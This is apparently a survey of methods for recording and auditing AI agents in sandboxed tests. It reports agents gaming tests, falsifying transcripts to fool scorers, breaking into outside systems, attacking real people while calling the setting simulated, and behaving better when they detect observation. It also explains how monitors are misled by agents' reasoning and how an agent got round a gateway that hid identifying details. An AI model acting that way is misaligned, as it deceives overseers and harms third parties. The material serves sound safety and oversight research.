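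Researchers can tie snapshots to the agent's actions instead of the clock. The harness in *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano et al., 2026) hashes the files in the agent's workspace before and after every tool call. It keeps the diffs and the command's full output in a journal that the sandboxed agent can't reach. This catches every lasting change to the workspace and assigns it to a call. But the random-offset formula no longer applies, and a file that a command creates and deletes before it finishes, such as the temporary file from `build.py`, never appears in the diffs, however often the command runs. A directory watcher and per-call snapshots work well together because the watcher picks up short-lived files and the snapshots catch edits that produce no event.

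### The writable layer of a container

Container software keeps an agent's file changes separate from the original files by default. A container starts from an image made of read-only layers, and the software adds one writable layer on top. When the agent edits a file from the image, the file system first copies it into the writable layer and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file from the image, the writable layer gets a marker that hides the original. A researcher on the host can list the changes with a single command, and Docker labels each entry as added, changed or deleted since the container's creation.

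This adds almost no overhead and requires no program inside the sandbox. However, the layer contains only the net result. A file that the agent created and later deleted leaves no entry, since there was no original to hide, and a file that it edited five times appears once, in its last version. Files that the agent only read don't appear either. Some entries have nothing to do with the agent. For example, the list in Docker's web server example includes changes under `/dev` and `/run`. Researchers can save a list before the agent starts and subtract it from the final one.

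They also need to copy the writable layer before the container is deleted, because the layer doesn't persist after that, according to Docker's *Storage drivers*. Many test platforms delete containers automatically at the end of a run. Shared directories and volumes (storage areas that outlive the container) are separate from the layer and need their own snapshots.

### Disk images and the OpenClaw study

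A disk image is a bit-by-bit copy of an entire disk. It includes the operating system's files, the agent's files, and often data from deleted files that hasn't been overwritten yet. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) used disk images to find out what data OpenClaw leaves behind. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's machine, takes requests through messaging apps, and can run commands, manage a calendar and schedule its own tasks.

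The researchers saved an image of a clean virtual machine running Debian Linux. They then installed OpenClaw, completed its set-up, sent it text and voice messages, added calendar events and had it start subagents, which are temporary agents that handle part of a job. After each action they saved another image. Software compared every image with the one before it and listed the files that had appeared, disappeared, or changed in name, content or time stamp. The researchers filtered out changes that the operating system makes by itself, opened the remaining files and compared the contents with what they had sent. They also read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it stores data.

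Much of the evidence survived. The session transcripts contained messages, tool calls with their arguments, and results. When a user deleted a session, OpenClaw only renamed the transcript file and removed it from an index. Backups of earlier settings and a history of scheduled jobs also remained. The job history helps an investigator pick out actions that no user had just requested. The transcripts also contained the model's reasoning, but only in the form that its provider returned, which is a summary for current Claude and Gemini models.

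Other traces disappeared quickly. OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old when its logger starts, so a researcher who takes one image at the end of a week may lose most of them. The list of subagent runs drops its entries after an hour by default, although the subagents' transcripts often remain. OpenClaw never stored the exact text given to the model at each step, so Gruber and Hilgert could only approximate it from memory files, settings and earlier tool calls.

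The same request did not always leave the same traces. When the researchers asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of recurring tasks. Directories and settings files were laid out the same way in each run, but the model's choice of tools and the notes it wrote varied. A difference between two images is therefore evidence of what happened in one run and doesn't establish what the agent usually does.

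Taking images from outside also helps guard against tampering with OpenClaw's own records, which are ordinary files on the agent's machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep a simple log of this kind, which malicious tools can overwrite. Later tampering can't affect an image, though any entries removed before it was taken will be missing.

Gruber and Hilgert left out main memory and network traffic. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examines programs that run language models on a personal computer, using disk images taken before and after installation. It also uses captures of the computer's memory taken during conversations, because memory often holds traces that never reach the disk. If an agent decrypts a message, reads it and exits, a memory capture at the right moment may be the only way to recover the text.

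### Network flow logs

A flow log has one line per connection, with the source and destination addresses, the ports, the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent in each direction. It's small enough to keep for months, and the gateway or the host can write it without relying on the sandbox. For `build.py`, the log would show that the container sent, say, 48,000 bytes to port 443 of the website's address in two seconds. Researchers could tell that the container had sent something large, but not what the data contained.

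Encryption hides the contents of an agent's network traffic. Gruber and Hilgert summarise an earlier investigation of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents, in which captured traffic showed connections to OpenAI's servers but none of the messages. To read the messages, researchers need either a proxy, such as METR's, whose certificate the sandbox trusts, or a probe that copies the text before it is encrypted.

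Programs in a container normally share one network address, so a flow log identifies the container but not the program. It also omits connections between programs in the same sandbox, because that traffic never passes the point where connections are logged.

### Tracing the kernel with eBPF

Kernel tracing can identify which process took an action when other records omit it. A Linux feature called eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and use memory safely. It then runs the program whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting or a file being opened, and the program reports the event to the recorder.

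Programs open files and make connections through system calls, so an agent can't avoid the trace by wording a command differently or writing a new script to do the same work. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) make this argument for this kind of monitoring in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. Their system assumes that the host's kernel, the eBPF programs and their stored data, and a recording program installed by an administrator can all be trusted. The recording program runs as a separate user, outside the agent's family of processes.

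All kernel tracing assumes that the agent hasn't taken over the kernel being traced. An agent that takes over the host's kernel also controls the recorder's source of information. A microVM makes this less likely but makes tracing harder, because the agent's individual file operations go to the microVM's own kernel. Researchers who want those details have to put the eBPF programs in that inner kernel, which an agent might compromise without leaving the virtual machine. They can send each event to the host immediately so that the records from before the compromise survive.

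### Matching events to tool calls

A raw trace is a long list of processes, file operations and connections. Before researchers can say that the agent's call to `build.py` sent a file to a website, they have to connect the entries in that list to the call. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, do this for agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which run on the same machine as the commands they issue:

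1. A probe on the machine's encryption library copies the prompts and replies that pass between the agent and its model, before encryption or after decryption.
2. Other probes record new processes, file openings and connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.
3. A matching program links each reply from the model to the events that it probably caused. It uses process lineage (which process started which), time (events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply) and arguments (a file name or web address that occurs both in the reply and in the event).
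4. A second language model reads the combined trace and assesses whether the actions fit the agent's task.

In one trial, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model correctly identified that the actions didn't fit the assigned job.

The clues work best together. When an agent compiles a large program, most of the file events come long after any half-second window has closed, but process lineage still connects them to the command. Lineage also separates two tool calls that run at once, whose events are interleaved. If a call starts a background process that writes a file a minute later, matching by time alone would assign the file to whichever call is running by then, while lineage traces it to the right one. A log from inotify has no process IDs, so researchers who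 rely on it can match events to calls only by time and file name.

When the harness runs outside the sandbox, as it does in Inspect, researchers already have the prompts without intercepting them. But the container platform starts the commands, so they don't descend from the harness's process. The harness can record the ID of the first process the platform starts for each call, and researchers can then attribute that process and its descendants to the call. The harness and the recorder may also run on machines with different clocks. If the clocks are two seconds apart, a half-second window will match events to the wrong reply, so researchers should measure the difference before the run.

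Lineage fails when a file carries the agent's influence to a process it did not start. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, handle this case by giving every process and file a mark, *m*, which is 1 if the agent may have influenced it and 0 otherwise. The agent's process starts with 1. Whenever an event could pass influence from *u* to *v*, the kernel program updates the mark of *v*:

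*m*(*v*) ← *m*(*v*) OR *m*(*u*).

Influence passes from a parent process to its child, and back to the parent when the child exits. It also passes from a process to a file it writes, and from a file to a process that reads it. In a prepared test, an agent's script wrote a file, another command renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script on the host read it later. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain, while Langfuse, a tool that logs events inside the agent's software, did not record the last part.

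The researchers ran the test 30 times with each of two versions of Agent-Warden on each of two types of processor, and the expected chain appeared in all 120 runs. This shows that the mechanism is reliable in a scenario designed for it, but doesn't give an error rate for ordinary work. Some links will be false, because marks never return to 0 while the process or file lasts, and a parent process receives a mark even if it ignores its child's output. Others will be missing, because Agent-Warden doesn't cover memory-mapped files or some newer methods of reading and writing, and marks on files vanish when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

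A single mark shows that the agent was involved but not which of its decisions mattered. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its kernel programs give each new prompt a number and pass that number through processes, files and network connections. In one test, an agent set up a scheduled job that later opened a connection. The system's scheduler ran the job, so the job's process did not descend from the agent's, but the script file still carried the number of the exchange in which the agent had written it. In a second test, AgentLoupe linked a harmful instruction, saved to a file in one session, to a later session in which the agent followed it.

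Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have missed both links. Its design supports this, since it follows only the agent's descendant processes within a short time window, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

| System | What it links | Added running time | Evidence that the links are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | A model's reply and the events soon after it | 0.4–4.9%, average 2.9% | Three case studies |
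| Agent-Warden | The agent and any process or file it may have influenced | 0.2–3.5% | One prepared scenario, 120 of 120 runs |
| AgentLoupe | A particular prompt and its later effects | 4.5–8.0% | Two case studies |

The overhead is low enough for nearly any experiment. Small differences in overhead between the systems aren't very informative, because each team used its own machines and tasks, and agents don't take the same number of steps every time. Accuracy is the bigger unknown, since none of the three teams measured how often its system makes a false link or misses a true one in everyday use. Researchers who want to attribute an event to a particular prompt should confirm the link by hand.

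### What an event means

Even a perfect match doesn't show why the agent took an action. Bobadilla and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to make a failing test pass and runs a command that comments out line 22 of the test file by putting a `#` in front of it. The file event is the same whether the agent was finding out what the line does or switching off a check that it couldn't satisfy.

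To record the purpose of each shell command, their harness runs it only if the model declares what kind of action it is, such as collecting information or making a lasting change, and gives a reason. The harness then compares the declared kind with what happened to the files. The researchers tried this with two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

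The agents cheated in 49 of the 400 completed runs. File changes contradicted the agent's declaration in only 3 of these runs, but in 44, including those 3, the agent openly gave the cheat as its reason. One agent described replacing a formula with a table of the expected answers. In the other 5 runs, neither the files nor the stated reasons revealed the cheating.

The figure of 3 is partly a result of the design. The agents made most of their edits with a file tool that needed no declared kind, so those edits could not contradict one. An alert for any change to the tests would have flagged the 16 runs in which the agent tampered with them, but also some possible repairs, since the test files in four tasks were already broken. In the other 33 runs, the agent cheated by tailoring its program to the faulty test. It edited the file it was supposed to edit, and nothing about the event was unusual.

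Researchers therefore need the transcript as well as the outside record. The outside record shows what changed, and the reasons the agent gives in the transcript help explain why, if the agent is candid and nobody has altered the transcript.

### Never run what the agent can write

A recorder usually has more access than the agent it records. It can read every file in the sandbox, write to the protected log and sometimes load programs into the kernel. If it runs a file the agent has written, the agent's code gains the same access. The recorder should therefore never execute anything the agent can write. For example, AgentDFIR, an open-source tool for collecting evidence about AI agents, never executes suspect programs when it looks for AI software on a machine.

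A recorder can easily break the rule by accident. It might call the hashing program installed in the container, which the agent could have replaced. Some development tools run commands named in a project's settings, so even checking the project's status can run something the agent chose. A safer recorder uses its own programs, stored where the agent can't write, and only copies, hashes and compares the agent's files. To find out what an agent's program does, researchers can run a copy in a new sandbox that contains no credentials and no part of the record, then delete the sandbox.

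## Can the record of a run be trusted?

Researchers can get a false picture of a run even when they have both a transcript and an outside record. The record may have gaps, the agent may have altered it, the reader may overlook what matters, or the agent's written reasoning may persuade the reader of something untrue. These problems need different remedies, because more sensors won't help a reader who believes a false explanation and careful reading can't recover an event that nobody recorded.

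Most of the evidence comes from investigations in the summer of 2026, after agents in security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached other companies' systems. Investigators had to work out what happened from records that were weeks or months old.

### Gaps in the record

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts from agents that had exchanged messages without permission, and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on a server. Every message should correspond to an action in some transcript, so the team checked one record against the other by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one.

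The team concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the message activity. With a sample of 100, such a figure could be off by about six percentage points either way by chance. Most transcripts were missing a little of what their agent had done, partly because container resets returned an agent's environment to an earlier state and removed the latest entries from its transcript. Messages the agent had already sent survived because they were stored on another server.

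The copy of the messages was also incomplete. It came from one location, which OpenAI estimated held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same software. That estimate doesn't include files that some agents had passed through outside services.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way is useful for reconstructing an attack, but it can't show how common the behaviour was because it leaves out agents that did nothing suspicious.

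### Silence and test events

A gap in the record is hardest to notice when the record is empty, because the log looks the same whether the recorder failed or the agent was idle. *The Observation System*, a hobbyist's report on a project from early 2026, describes this failure. An agent built on the model Kimi K2.5 worked in a Docker container and saved its findings there. A transfer program copied the files to the host. An observer built on Claude Opus ran about every three hours, read any new files and wrote a log entry.

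The transfer program stopped around the first cycle because of a scheduling conflict, and for the next 15 cycles the observer analysed identical empty directories. Meanwhile, the agent kept working, and its container held 61 files by the end of the experiment. The observer's log entries passed every automatic check because the checks covered only format. A health check listed the transfer program as stale throughout, but the observer carried on.

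The observer also wrongly blamed poor social ability for the agent's failure to form relationships on a social network for AI agents. A later repair session revealed 155 replies that had never reached the agent. This is one person's account of one set-up, so it can't show how often such failures occur, but the missing check is simple enough to add to any recorder.

A test event is a harmless action that researchers trigger on a schedule to check that it appears in the record. In the hobbyist's system, a small program in the container could have saved a file with a new random number before each cycle, and a program on the host could have looked for that number in the record. The number's absence in the second cycle would have revealed the fault.

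The test event has to start where the agent's own actions start and end where the reader sees the record, or part of the path goes untested. Giving each event a new number prevents an old entry from being mistaken for a new one. Files, processes and network connections often go through separate recorders, so each recorder needs its own test. A separate program should send the alarm if the event doesn't appear in the record, since a recorder that has stopped can't send one.

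If a test runs every *m* minutes and must arrive within *w* minutes, a recorder that stops for good triggers the alarm within *m* + *w* minutes. With a test every 10 minutes and a limit of 2, that's 12 minutes. A temporary interruption of *d* minutes can fall between tests, so the chance of catching it is min(1, *d*/*m*), the same formula as for snapshots.

Test events also give a rough measure of completeness. If a recorder lost 1% of events at random, it would record 300 test events in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). After 300 successes, researchers can be about 95% confident that the loss rate for such events is below 1%. Recorders tend to drop events when too many arrive at once, so some tests should run while the agent is busy. The test files could reveal to the agent that someone is recording, so they should sit in a directory that the recorder covers but the agent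 has no reason to open.

OpenAI has adopted a similar idea since its incident. It is adding sensors to host machines, along with automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work.

### When the agent alters the record

METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search behind this figure missed several cases that METR found by other means. METR couldn't rule out subtler alterations but thought them unlikely, because it would have expected to also see some cases of intermediate sophistication and found none. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people.

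OpenAI's technical report, by contrast, states that none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may have meant different logs from the transcripts it gave METR, but neither report makes this clear.

Researchers shouldn't rely on the harness's log alone. The harness can log only the results it receives, so the log is no more reliable than the sandbox that produced them. Researchers can check the log against an independent record kept outside the sandbox by matching tool calls to events on the host. Any call without a matching process, or process without a matching call, needs an explanation, though many will be innocent.

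The comparison works only if the agent couldn't have changed both records. It's unclear whether METR's copy of the messages meets this condition. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July 2026, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the servers that held the messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had edited any messages, because they had little reason to and METR's transcripts showed no successful attempt. But METR had no transcripts from the agents that broke into those servers, so it couldn't check what they did there.

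The recorder can send each entry straight to a machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes or deletions. Some logs also store a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so later edits can be detected. Neither measure can show that an entry was true when it was written.

Separate records proved useful at OpenAI, where cybersecurity monitoring, rather than a review of transcripts, raised the alarms on 27 June and 19 July. The June alert concerned a scan of the internal research network, about two weeks before agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Responders traced the scan to a security test and advised that the test did not need to stop. The record was good enough in this case, but the responders underestimated what it meant.

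### What readers miss

Often nobody reads the record. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, automatically and after the fact. Sampling can easily miss rare events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The search began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

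The search still missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set, which contained the incident, in August while gathering material for METR. Reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the missing ones weren't among them.

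Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A filter first selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test. A search that catches half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The four cases were also similar, because the same outside company had built all the tests involved, so a method that finds one is likely to find the rest. A harmful run that left no sign of internet access in its transcript would never have reached the second stage. Researchers could measure the miss rate better by planting transcripts of varied, known incidents and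 counting how many the search finds.

Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed both transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Network logs would have made the review easier, because if a test should be offline, a single completed connection to an outside address is enough to raise an alarm, and nobody has to interpret the agent's reasoning.

METR had far fewer transcripts, but many of them ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 working years. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 of computing credit and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

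The agents that helped METR analyze the incident made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR took some time to notice such errors and expects that others remain. It judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but the investigation would have been impossible at that speed without AI. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident, which created a conflict of interest of sorts. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

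Anthropic also used language models to classify much of its material and couldn't check every result by hand. It trusts comparisons between experimental conditions more than absolute rates. If a grader misses a third of the harmful actions in both conditions, the counts will be too low but their ratio will still be right. The comparison fails if the grader's error rate is higher in one condition, for instance because the agent's explanations are more convincing there.

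People make comparable errors. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

### When the agent's reasoning persuades the reader

Anthropic tested whether one of its after-the-fact monitors, a language model that reads transcripts, would have caught the incidents. In one incident, the agent, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, although it was on the real internet. The monitor treated this claim as true and flagged about 1% of the agent's actions. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

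Removing the agent's reasoning from the monitor's input doesn't always help. In another incident, the monitor would have raised an alarm, but probably only because the agent had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. Given only the actions and results, the monitor raised no alarm. It therefore makes sense to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person examine any run that either version flags, although this produces more false alarms.

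METR's analysis agents were open to the same kind of influence, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository under an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

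Human investigators can be persuaded by a model's statements too. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, and judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based solely on the model's own statements.

Anthropic showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run, on its own, to separate instances of the same model. They judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the agent had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison shows that the model could recognise the evidence when it saw it without the agent's commentary. It can't establish what the agent believed, because the separate instances hadn't been through the preceding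 hours of work. Investigators can likewise judge the tool results and outside records before reading the agent's reasoning.

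## Do agents know they are being watched, and does it change what they do?

A complete and accurate record can still mislead researchers if the agent behaved unusually because it suspected someone would check. Studies of people have the same problem, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Researchers have to find out whether an agent notices signs of observation and, separately, whether noticing them changes what it does. Models from 2026 often notice them. There is less evidence about how this affects their actions, and the effect differs from model to model.

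The observer effect is the rate of a behaviour when signs of observation are present minus its rate when they are absent. If an agent disables a failing check in 8% of runs when its prompt mentions a monitor and in 20% of runs when it doesn't, the observer effect is −12 percentage points.

### Why a study needs three conditions

The obvious experiment is to tell one group of agents that someone is watching and another that nobody is. But "you are not being watched" is also a sign of observation, because ordinary work instructions seldom mention watchers and the sentence suggests that its writer is curious about what the agent does when alone. The agent may believe the sentence or suspect a trap.

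Researchers therefore need a third group of agents that gets no message about observers. These invented results show what they would miss without it:

| Told watched | Told unwatched | Told nothing | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 20% | 19% | The agent normally acts as if unobserved, and a warning restrains it |
| 8% | 20% | 9% | The agent normally acts as if observed, and the denial loosens it |
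| 8% | 20% | 30% | Any mention of observers makes the agent more careful, even a denial |

A study with only the first two groups would find a difference of −12 points in every row. Most agents at work get no message about observers, so the third group is also the closest to ordinary use. An agent in that group may still find clues in its files or task that it is being watched, so the group shows how the agent behaves under whatever suspicion it forms by itself.

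An experiment on a different subject supports the view that silence is a separate condition. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small open-weight models repeatedly call a tool that occasionally failed. In some runs, the models had to explain every failure immediately, and in others nobody asked them to explain anything. Across all the runs pooled together, explanations got shorter as failures became rarer. But the models required to explain failures immediately wrote their longest explanations when one call in 20 failed. When nobody asked, one model still volunteered reports on its confidence throughout the session, while the other two did so only once, as boilerplate. Nobody could have predicted what the models did unasked from what they did when asked.

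The three groups should differ in nothing except the message. Even a harmless extra sentence can change what a model does, so a careful study adds a fourth group that gets an irrelevant notice of the same length. Researchers also need enough runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

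For 8% and 20%, that is about 130 runs per group. For 8% and 10%, it is about 3,200.

### The Synthetic Hawthorne Effect

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, tested whether messages about observers change how a model writes. They had four agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, debate whether artificial intelligence is conscious. They ran 100 ten-round debates, 20 for each of five messages in the prompt.

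Their main measure was the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. They calculated how much it rose between the first and last rounds, and they also measured the length of the messages:

| Message in the prompt | Average rise in the ratio | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are watching and evaluating | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
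| The session is under observation, by nobody in particular | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
| An automated auditor is watching, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is watching, and this is a closed sandbox | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| University researchers are the audience but aren't monitoring | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call the pattern a "Synthetic Hawthorne Effect". The five averages differ by more than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.031). After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the agents under evaluation by university researchers and the agents with a passive audience differed reliably from each other. The most relevant comparison here is between agents told that researchers were watching and agents told that nobody was. They differed by 4.3 points, about two thirds of a standard deviation, which was not statistically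 significant. The clearest result was that agents with a passive audience wrote messages about 3% longer.

Every group received a message about observers, so the study can't show whether the watched agents changed their style, the unwatched ones did, or both. The paper also describes the automated auditor condition inconsistently, as surveillance by a machine in one passage and as a reworded promise of privacy in another. The study's measure, the type-token ratio, tends to rise when a text gets shorter. If the agents wrote less in later rounds, the ratio would have gone up without any change in vocabulary.

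The replication is hard to accept. The paper reports two independent sets of 20 debates for four of the conditions, but its total of 100 debates is too few to include a second set. In three of those four conditions, the two averages agree to a tenth of a percentage point. Debates varied so much that independent averages would typically differ by one or two points, and three matches this close would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The two sets probably overlapped. The study also used only one model and one topic, the nature of the debaters themselves, so it is at most a hint that messages about observers affect style.

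### From wording to action

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found that agents under observation used more numbered lists and bold headings. Agents in every condition took the same philosophical positions at a similar level, and their tone was no more positive or negative under observation. The researchers don't claim that the agents acted differently, and the formatting changes are weak evidence about whether an agent would delete a file when it thought nobody would find out.

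In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its operators would not see the exchange. Researchers took the transcript of a security test in which the model had treated the real internet as a simulation. They stopped the transcript at various points and inserted a question about whether the model's actions might cause real harm. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to the ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

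Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people, though it doesn't consider the effect large. The model may also have been reacting to the new phrasing, since Anthropic found that rewording such questions changed the answers. Anthropic compared an ordinary question with a promise of privacy, so the comparison has the same gap as a study with two groups. Even with the promise, nearly three quarters of the answers acknowledged no harm.

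Admitting that harm was possible also did little to change the model's behavior. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or reduced its actions in only 7% of cases. In another test, they edited the evidence just before the model committed to a harmful plan and re-ran it from there. With evidence that the target was real, the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

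AISI saw the same mismatch when it rebuilt a July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 had targeted people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Agents can also act differently when they see signs of observation. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%.

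The result comes from one environment tested over a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. No group was promised privacy, either. But the test measured what the agent did, and the difference for Fable 5.2 is large. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from a public benchmark whose scoring had unintended flaws. That would make sense if the model avoids shortcuts it recognises as bait and takes others, but two tasks aren't enough to establish this.

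### What an agent can find out about its surroundings

An agent may suspect it is being watched even if no one tells it. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, in a sandbox on their research platform. They blocked outside network access except for internal gateways to language models. They told the agent to find out all it could about its deployment, including the purpose.

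OpenClaw identified AISI by name from network settings and security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username left in a configuration file. It also worked out which cloud company owned the hardware and how AISI handled its connections to language models. One request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had adapted for its research, from which the agent reconstructed an accurate timeline of the institute's research themes. It concluded from these details and its existing knowledge of AISI's work that it was inside a sandboxed evaluation.

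AISI tried to remove the clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found more inventive ways to recover the same information. When the researchers added a gateway to hide addresses containing the institute's name, the agent bypassed it and identified AISI another way.

OpenClaw was prompted to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover, but not how often an agent with other work would look. Still, an agent may read the same settings while fixing a network fault or searching for a missing file. The discovery also creates a second risk, because an agent that can contact outside services might include an employee's name or details of the research in a request.

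AISI warns that the natural response, removing everything that could identify the sandbox, may not work, because an agent can infer from an empty environment that it is in a test. A computer that someone uses for work has old drafts, half-finished projects and badly named folders, so a machine that holds only the files needed for one task looks as if someone prepared it.

### Telling a test from ordinary work

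Researchers can make a test resemble ordinary use instead of removing clues that it is a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's tool calls. The simulations were often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output. The team therefore inspected the requests that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sends to its model, and built a version of Petri that copied Claude Code's tools and behaviour.

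To test how realistic the simulation was, researchers used records of AISI staff working with Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each record, and the researchers ran those tasks again in the simulation. They then showed each model one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to come from a test. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of the others did worse than chance.

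A small flaw in the comparison is that the model judging each pair had also written the simulated transcript, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written all the real ones. Part of Opus's 62% may therefore have come from recognising its own style.

The models identified the simulation much more easily when its task offered a chance to sabotage safety research. They often explained that the situation was more sensitive and higher-stakes than the everyday coding in the other transcript. Souly and colleagues distinguish this task-driven awareness from environment-driven awareness, which comes from cues such as implausible tool output. Better simulation reduces only environment-driven awareness. An agent asked to retrain its own replacement has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the files are.

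The team also counted how often models suggested, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Models that mentioned a test often went on to treat the situation as real, so a mention doesn't show a firm belief. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI had no access to its reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't suspect one.

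The team found no confirmed sabotage by any of the models. Souly and colleagues caution that a model might commit sabotage only when it was confident it would not be caught. AISI has since expanded these tests and used them on newer models, including pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

### How often models suspect a test

Later figures are higher. In testing for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. According to the same report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

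Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a different method and produced a lower number. Software looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity, and a language model then judged whether those signs were connected to something Mythos 5.2 chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit found such a connection in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

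| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unprompted mentions of a possible test | 26.5–36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | Unprompted mentions of a possible test | 12.7–17.1% |
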